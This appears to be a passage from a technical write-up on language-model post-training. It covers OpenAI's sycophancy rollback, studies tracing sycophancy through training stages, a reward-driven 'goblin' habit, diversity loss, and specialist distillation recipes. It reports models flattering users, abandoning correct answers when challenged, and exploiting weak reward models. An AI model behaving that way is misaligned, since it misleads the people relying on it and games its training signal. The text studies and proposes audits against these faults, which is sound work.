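OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

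OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so it could easily miss the same problem that the new reward missed. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well.

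The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. A smaller team that trains on thumbs-up votes, for example with KTO, runs the same risk.

### How much of sycophancy comes from preferences

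Measurements suggest that human preferences are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

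The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias may depend on who judges and what they are asked to judge. In three other datasets, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that the preferred replies to requests for personal advice had more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

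Rubrics can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for 20 values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded not correcting users even when they had the facts wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small Llama models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The rate was higher for all 20 values than for their opposites, but rubrics for randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

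Sycophancy may also arise before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy rates, in per cent, for two of them:

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
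| Adopts the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Across three models and three tests, the preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after that stage was in OLMo 3's opinion score, during training with a verifier. These results don't rule out user ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because Tülu 3's preference labels came from GPT-4o and OLMo 3 used pairs written by larger and smaller models.

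In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", while every later version abandoned it more often than its base. Yang and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in base models, but their test used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Both teams found substantial sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning. In Yao and colleagues' tests, DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Developers therefore need to check their fine-tuning examples as well as their preference pairs.

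Commercial models also tend to side with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Each request revealed which way the user was leaning, and on average every model gave more arguments for that side than against it. The tendency has not increased since 2024.

Users may not want more sycophancy. In an experiment with 1,500 people, participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale than the normal chatbot. Talking to the normal chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, so biased advice can still inform people.

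### How a rewarded habit spreads

Training can also exaggerate a harmless detail. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4.

The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, its replies contained about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other replies.

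The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The policy uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one case can also make it more likely in the other.

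Reusing the model's outputs can then create a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring replies mention goblins.
2. Training makes such replies more common.
3. Developers use some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next model learns the habit from those examples, and further training can strengthen it.

If a phrase appears in one reply in 1,000 and each training round doubles its frequency, it will appear in 32 in 1,000 after five rounds. A reader who sees only one reply would have little reason to object at any stage.

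OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. An instruction can hide a habit in one product, but the model may still pass it on if its outputs are reused as training data.

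### Loss of variety

Preference training can turn a slight majority preference into a nearly uniform style. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer a reply that opens with a question and 45% prefer one that opens with a statement. The Bradley–Terry scores of the two replies differ by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If both openings were equally likely before training, the best policy with β at 0.1 uses the question 88% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it almost never uses the statement. It would match the labellers' 55–45 split only with β at 1.

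*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models can lose variety in their outputs at different stages of training. It compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. The Think models lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct models lost most of theirs in DPO, especially on summaries and reasoning about code. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

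After supervised fine-tuning, Think retained only 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. Some of that loss is welcome, because the model answered 92% of the questions correctly and so made fewer distinct mistakes. The trained models still made logically distinct claims, which suggests they lost more variety in wording than in ideas.

A developer can check whether a model has become repetitive by sampling 20 replies to one open-ended request, such as one for a short story, and comparing their openings, structure and names. A single reply may look excellent even if the other 19 are nearly identical to it.

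Raising β preserves more variety but also limits what the model learns from its reward. Diverse preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, rewards variety directly. It chooses the most unusual reply among those that pass a quality threshold, which is needed because nonsense is also unusual, and rejects the most typical reply among those that fail. More varied training text can also help, as Maiya and colleagues found with conversations between two copies of a model.

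### A short audit

The following checks cover all four faults:

1. **Compare rewarded and unrewarded replies.** For each prompt, separate the high-scoring replies from the low-scoring ones, or the chosen from the rejected. Count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold passages and individual words, then look for the largest differences. Rare words need large samples: detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 replies to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 replies in each group. Checking thousands of words will also produce many false alarms, so repeat the comparison on separate datasets.

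2. **Test outside the trained condition.** Run the same prompts with and without the personality's instructions, and include coding, email and other tasks where the voice should barely show. For sycophancy, use claims that are true as well as false, and challenge correct answers with "Are you sure?" If the product remembers its users, test with those memories too. A short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini.

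3. **Read samples.** Ask people who know the intended voice to hold long conversations with the model and to read many replies to the same prompt side by side. Record vague complaints as well as specific ones, and decide before testing who can delay a launch because of them.

4. **Filter outputs before reusing them.** Compare word and format frequencies in the proposed training data with those in an earlier model's replies or in human writing. Check suspicious words in context before removing them, since most of the frogs that OpenAI found were legitimate. Then repeat the first check on the next model, in case the habit has survived under a different word.

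## Putting both kinds of training into one model

A chat model uses the same weights to solve equations and to reassure nervous users, so training it for one task can change how it does the other. Lanchantin and colleagues kept both skills in an 8-billion-parameter model by mixing the two kinds of prompt in every batch. Most developers of released models, who have many more skills to combine, have trained for them in successive stages. In 2026, several began training separate specialist models and then teaching one model to imitate them all.

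### One stage after another

The first three rows of the table follow *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects podcast in which Lambert and Timbers, former colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, go through the main published recipes. The last row follows *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Stages, in order | Where preferences enter |
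|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, repeated for six rounds | The reward model that selects examples, and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024), Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT on readable examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on selected replies, final reinforcement learning | One of the rewards in the final stage |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | SFT, RLVR, reinforcement learning on software engineering, reinforcement learning on preferences | A reward during RLVR and again in the last stage |

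Meta used Llama 3's reward model only to filter replies. In each round, a model generated several replies to every prompt, the reward model selected the best ones for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO followed. Meta used the best models from each round in the next. Choosing the best of a few replies exploits a reward model's errors much less than thousands of reinforcement learning updates do, so this design probably limited over-optimisation. Repeating the rounds also kept the replies fairly close to what the current model would generate.

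The Allen Institute for AI made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the last stage of Tülu 3's training. Lambert recalls in *Q&A 3* that RLVR left the model's unrelated skills intact, which makes it suitable as a final stage even though its reward is so narrow. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on chat last is riskier. Lambert also says the recipe was simple because the institute was too small to staff a more complicated one. For Olmo 3, the team added reasoning to the existing three stages instead of rebuilding the recipe around reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had. Lambert thinks this was easier but left less room for later improvement.

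DeepSeek-R1's last training stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning and a learned preference reward for general requests. Keeping the rule-based rewards partly protects accuracy, because an update that raises the preference reward but makes the model worse at mathematics loses reward on the mathematics prompts. R1's programming results still fell, which showed that the protection was incomplete.

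NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task at once in its RLVR stage, including chat and safety. Training on all of them together gave steady gains, while training on any single one caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Software engineering got a separate stage because each attempt takes much longer to generate and would have held up the rest of the batch. The preference stage came last, to improve instruction following and the general quality of conversation. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which runs on local machines, NVIDIA instead trained on preferences first and on tool use and programming afterwards.

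### Why DPO left the leading recipes

In the Interconnects conversation, Timbers says DPO disappeared from the leading recipes when DeepSeek-R1 came out. Olmo 3 still used it, but almost every other leading developer now uses preferences as a reward during reinforcement learning.

Lambert's explanation is that, before DPO, Olmo 3 was trained on supervised examples written largely by Qwen and DeepSeek models, which differ a lot from what its own base model would write. Imitating them leaves small flaws that DPO then corrects. Developers with more elaborate recipes make more of their examples from their own models' replies, so DPO has less to correct. Lambert still expects DPO to help a team that is building its first recipe and wants gains for little computation.

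Timbers replied that preference tuning may be underrated, and that some of these changes may be due more to fashion than to careful experiments. Timbers cited Nemotron 3 Super, whose preference stage had supposedly brought "pretty massive gains".

NVIDIA's report gives no scores from before the preference stage, so it does not confirm those gains. The finished model scored 73.9% on the second version of Arena-Hard, close to the 75.2% of a Qwen model of similar size and well below the 90.3% of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Comparing scores before and after the last stage would still miss part of the effect, because NVIDIA had already used the preference reward throughout RLVR.

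An earlier NVIDIA model provides better evidence. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that two rounds of preference training raised a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1% to 88.1%. The training maximised the scores that a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave to the reasoning model's replies. NVIDIA had not designed the prompts or the reward model for mathematics, science or code, and suspects that the training helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had. Some of the gain may come from longer replies, which can raise Arena-Hard scores.

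Both models, however, learned from their own new replies, scored by a reward model, so neither is evidence for offline DPO. A preference stage can therefore be worth having even if Lambert is right that DPO has become less useful. Convenience probably matters too, because a developer who already runs reinforcement learning on new replies can add preferences by adding a judge, whereas DPO needs its own stage, data and tuning.

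NVIDIA also used DPO mainly to teach accuracy rather than voice in a smaller model for text, images and video, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026). The DPO stage came directly after supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA sampled replies to visual tasks, checked whether the outcomes were correct and trained on the resulting labels, using DPO together with a loss on single replies.

### Training specialists

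Adding more tasks to one reinforcement learning run eventually causes problems. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes others worse. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA adds that each task gets a smaller share of every batch. The RLVR stage for that 550-billion-parameter model covered about 15 kinds of task with 512 prompts per batch, so an even split would give each kind about 34.

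Both companies therefore trained a separate specialist for each area and then combined them. It does not matter if a specialist gets worse at everything outside its own area, because the final model learns from it only on prompts from that area. Lambert also sees an organisational benefit, since teams can work on different specialists at the same time.

DeepSeek reached this design in steps. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialists, used their replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning and finished with one mixed run of GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the last two steps with *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model (the student) writes its own replies and the specialists (the teachers) score them. Xiaomi had already used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash and called it multi-teacher on-policy distillation. By September 2026, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026),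 DeepSeek was distilling more than 40 teachers into one student.

Other developers have used simpler recipes. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions of three specialist models, followed by a further round of reinforcement learning. The published recipe for Kimi K2.5 does not mention this kind of distillation. Timbers says it is unclear how much better on-policy distillation is than fine-tuning on specialists' replies.

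### How a teacher scores each token

One step of on-policy distillation works as follows:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt from one area, such as mathematics or chat.
2. The software sends the reply to the teacher for that area. The teacher writes nothing, and only calculates how probable it would have made each token.
3. Each token receives an advantage, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
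4. The student's weights change so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages become less likely.

Suppose the student answers the user who is panicking about a presentation, and a chat teacher scores the reply. The probabilities here are invented:

| Token in the student's reply | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly", a stock opening | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
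| A word both models find equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The first word of a sentence about the user's nerves | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 |

GRPO would give all three tokens the same advantage, based on a single score for the whole reply. The teacher scores each token separately, and the opening scores worst. This is useful for voice, where a reply may be good apart from one phrase. Because every token provides a training signal, one reply per prompt can be enough. NVIDIA found no benefit from sampling more than one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whereas the model's RLVR stage had used 16 replies per prompt.

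On average, these updates reduce KL(student ‖ teacher). This has the same formula as the KL penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference policy, so minimising it pulls the student towards a better model instead of holding it near its starting point. If the teacher began as a copy of the student, the advantages in a reply initially add up to the teacher's log-ratio against its own starting point. DPO's implicit reward is β times this log-ratio.

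Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. Xiaomi scores only the tokens that the student actually wrote, and by default adds an advantage from a verifier or other outcome reward:

advantage = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token) + α × outcome advantage

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this should measure the KL divergence more faithfully. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, it brought no improvement and did worse on some agent tasks. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities becomes unreliable when the student has written something the teacher would rarely write.

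### What the student learns from its teachers

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports how much of each specialist's lead the student gained over two rounds of distillation. The benchmarks in the table test command-line work, repairs to real software, checkable instructions, programming contests and expert-level questions, in that order:

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Specialist | Share of gap closed |
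|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| IFBench | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On command-line tasks, the student outperformed its specialist teacher, perhaps because it had also learned from the teacher for office work. The student gained least on hard self-contained questions. The reasoning teacher had extra fine-tuning on a DeepSeek model's solutions, which the student never saw. A teacher can only score what the student writes, so it can rarely pass on a line of reasoning that the student almost never attempts.

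Teachers with a very different training history caused a similar problem. The student's replies were unlike the data these teachers had been trained on, which made their scores less useful. NVIDIA addressed this by lightly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's kind of data before distillation. On GDPVal, a test of office work, the student started at 28.9 and the teacher scored 49.5. Distillation raised the student's score to 46.7 with this warm-up and to 35.3 without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made almost no difference.

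If this account is right, voice should be easy to distil, because a student model can usually write both the stock phrase and the better one and only needs to change how often it uses each. NVIDIA trained a chat teacher for Ultra, but its table of distillation results includes no benchmark for chat preferences or writing, so those results don't test the prediction.

That chat teacher shows how preference training has changed since InstructGPT. NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it built the reward model from Ultra. The reward model reasons about two replies before scoring and ranking them, and can judge them against written principles. After each round, NVIDIA used internal chat tests to find weaknesses and collected data to address them. It could also redirect the next round by giving the reward model new principles, without retraining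 it.

### Giving chat its own share of the training

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's next model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, combined the two kinds of reward twice. In the main reinforcement learning stage, verifiers scored some replies and a preference reward model scored others. NVIDIA then copied the resulting model, trained the copies as specialists and distilled them back into it. The chat specialist, called the alignment teacher, learned mainly from preferences. Its reward model compared each reply with one from Google's Gemma 4 31B and averaged the scores from several rubrics.

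The benchmarks did not all improve at the same speed. Some peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, so NVIDIA split the process in two:

| Source of the scores | Share of prompts, first stage | Share of prompts, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent teacher | 35% | – |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% | – |
| Alignment teacher | 20% | 30% |
| Vision and video teachers | 15% | 60% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

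The second stage concentrated on chat and vision, which had improved more slowly. To protect the other skills, NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first stage as the teacher for agent and reasoning prompts. The advantage is zero as long as the student matches the copy, and training pulls the student back when it drifts. The copy serves the same purpose as the reference policy in earlier methods, but only for agent and reasoning prompts.

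NVIDIA also softened the second stage's targets. It replaced the teacher's probability for each token with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. For "Certainly" in the example, the mixture is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.246, and the advantage shrinks from −2.30 to −0.20. No token's advantage can fall below log 0.8 = −0.22, so a few tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability cannot dominate an update.

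The results for chat depend on who judges. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, with a Gemini model as the judge, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3%. Preliminary ratings from people's votes on Text Arena, the text section of Chatbot Arena, show no such lead:

| Text Arena rating | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1413 ± 12 | 1445 ± 7 |
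| Adjusted for style | 1420 ± 12 | 1426 ± 7 |
| Adjusted for factuality | 1441 ± 20 | 1386 ± 12 |

The newer model leads only after the adjustment for factuality. NVIDIA had tracked the alignment teacher's progress on an internal chat benchmark. If the high score comes from that same benchmark, it may partly reflect choices that suited the test. The newer model also scored 12 points lower than Ultra on IFBench, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the emphasis on chat.

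### Does reasoning training harm writing or general ability?

Reasoning training often helps with other tasks that have correct answers. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash's coding specialist in about 120,000 software environments and saw improvements in mathematics and general reasoning too. NVIDIA used questions from subjects such as the humanities and sociology in the last stage of training for Ultra's reasoning teacher, and the model's scores also rose in science and mathematics.

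Those benchmarks do not measure prose. Xiaomi's report is more informative here, because it gives scores from before and after distillation for both reasoning and writing:

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | The student itself | 54.1 |
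| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | The student itself | 86.2 |

Creative writing fell by 3.9 points while mathematics and programming rose by about 5. Xiaomi had specialists for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, reasoning and safety, but lists none for writing. The best available teacher for writing was the student's own earlier version, which could at most have kept its writing from getting worse.

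This is weak evidence that reasoning training damages prose. It is one result from one benchmark, with a model as the judge and no reported margin of error. Distillation also changed many skills at once, so the fall might have come from the safety or tool-use teachers. The score for Arena-Hard's other prompts rose by 4.1 points even though they had no specialist either. The finished model still scored 86.2 on creative writing, above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 76.7 but below GPT-5's 92.2.

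If a model trained mostly on mathematics and code writes mediocre prose, the cause may be that little of its reward depended on prose. This is at least as plausible as the training having damaged its writing. Willingness to admit ignorance is a similar case, because rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. NVIDIA gave one of Ultra's teachers a reward for declining to answer when uncertain, and adjusted the reward during training to avoid losing too much accuracy. Ultra's score for avoiding false answers then rose from 46.3 to 78.7 during distillation. A reward for good prose might protect writing in the same way, provided that the judge can tell good prose from bad.

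To tell whether training damaged a model's writing or just did too little to improve it, a developer would have to save the model after each stage and have people compare the versions' writing blind. The published reports contain little evidence of this kind. NVIDIA's main results table for Nemotron 3.5 Super has about 40 rows, and only one measures chat preference.

### What developers leave out

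Closed developers reveal much less. Anthropic and OpenAI have not explained how they combine voice training with reasoning training in their current models. Outsiders do not know the order of the stages, how much weight each reward gets, or whether these companies distil specialists. If a new version of a closed model writes worse than the last, users can't tell whether the cause was reasoning training, a change in the preference data or a different set of fine-tuning examples.

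Lambert told Timbers that laboratories are most reluctant to share how they divide computing power between kinds of training, because the division shows where they expect progress and where they feel weak. He also cautions that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, whose published recipes look simple, may have more in common with the specialist recipes than their reports suggest. He would like NVIDIA to release some of its teacher models, along with the student model as it was before distillation, so that other researchers could repeat the merging step and measure its effects.
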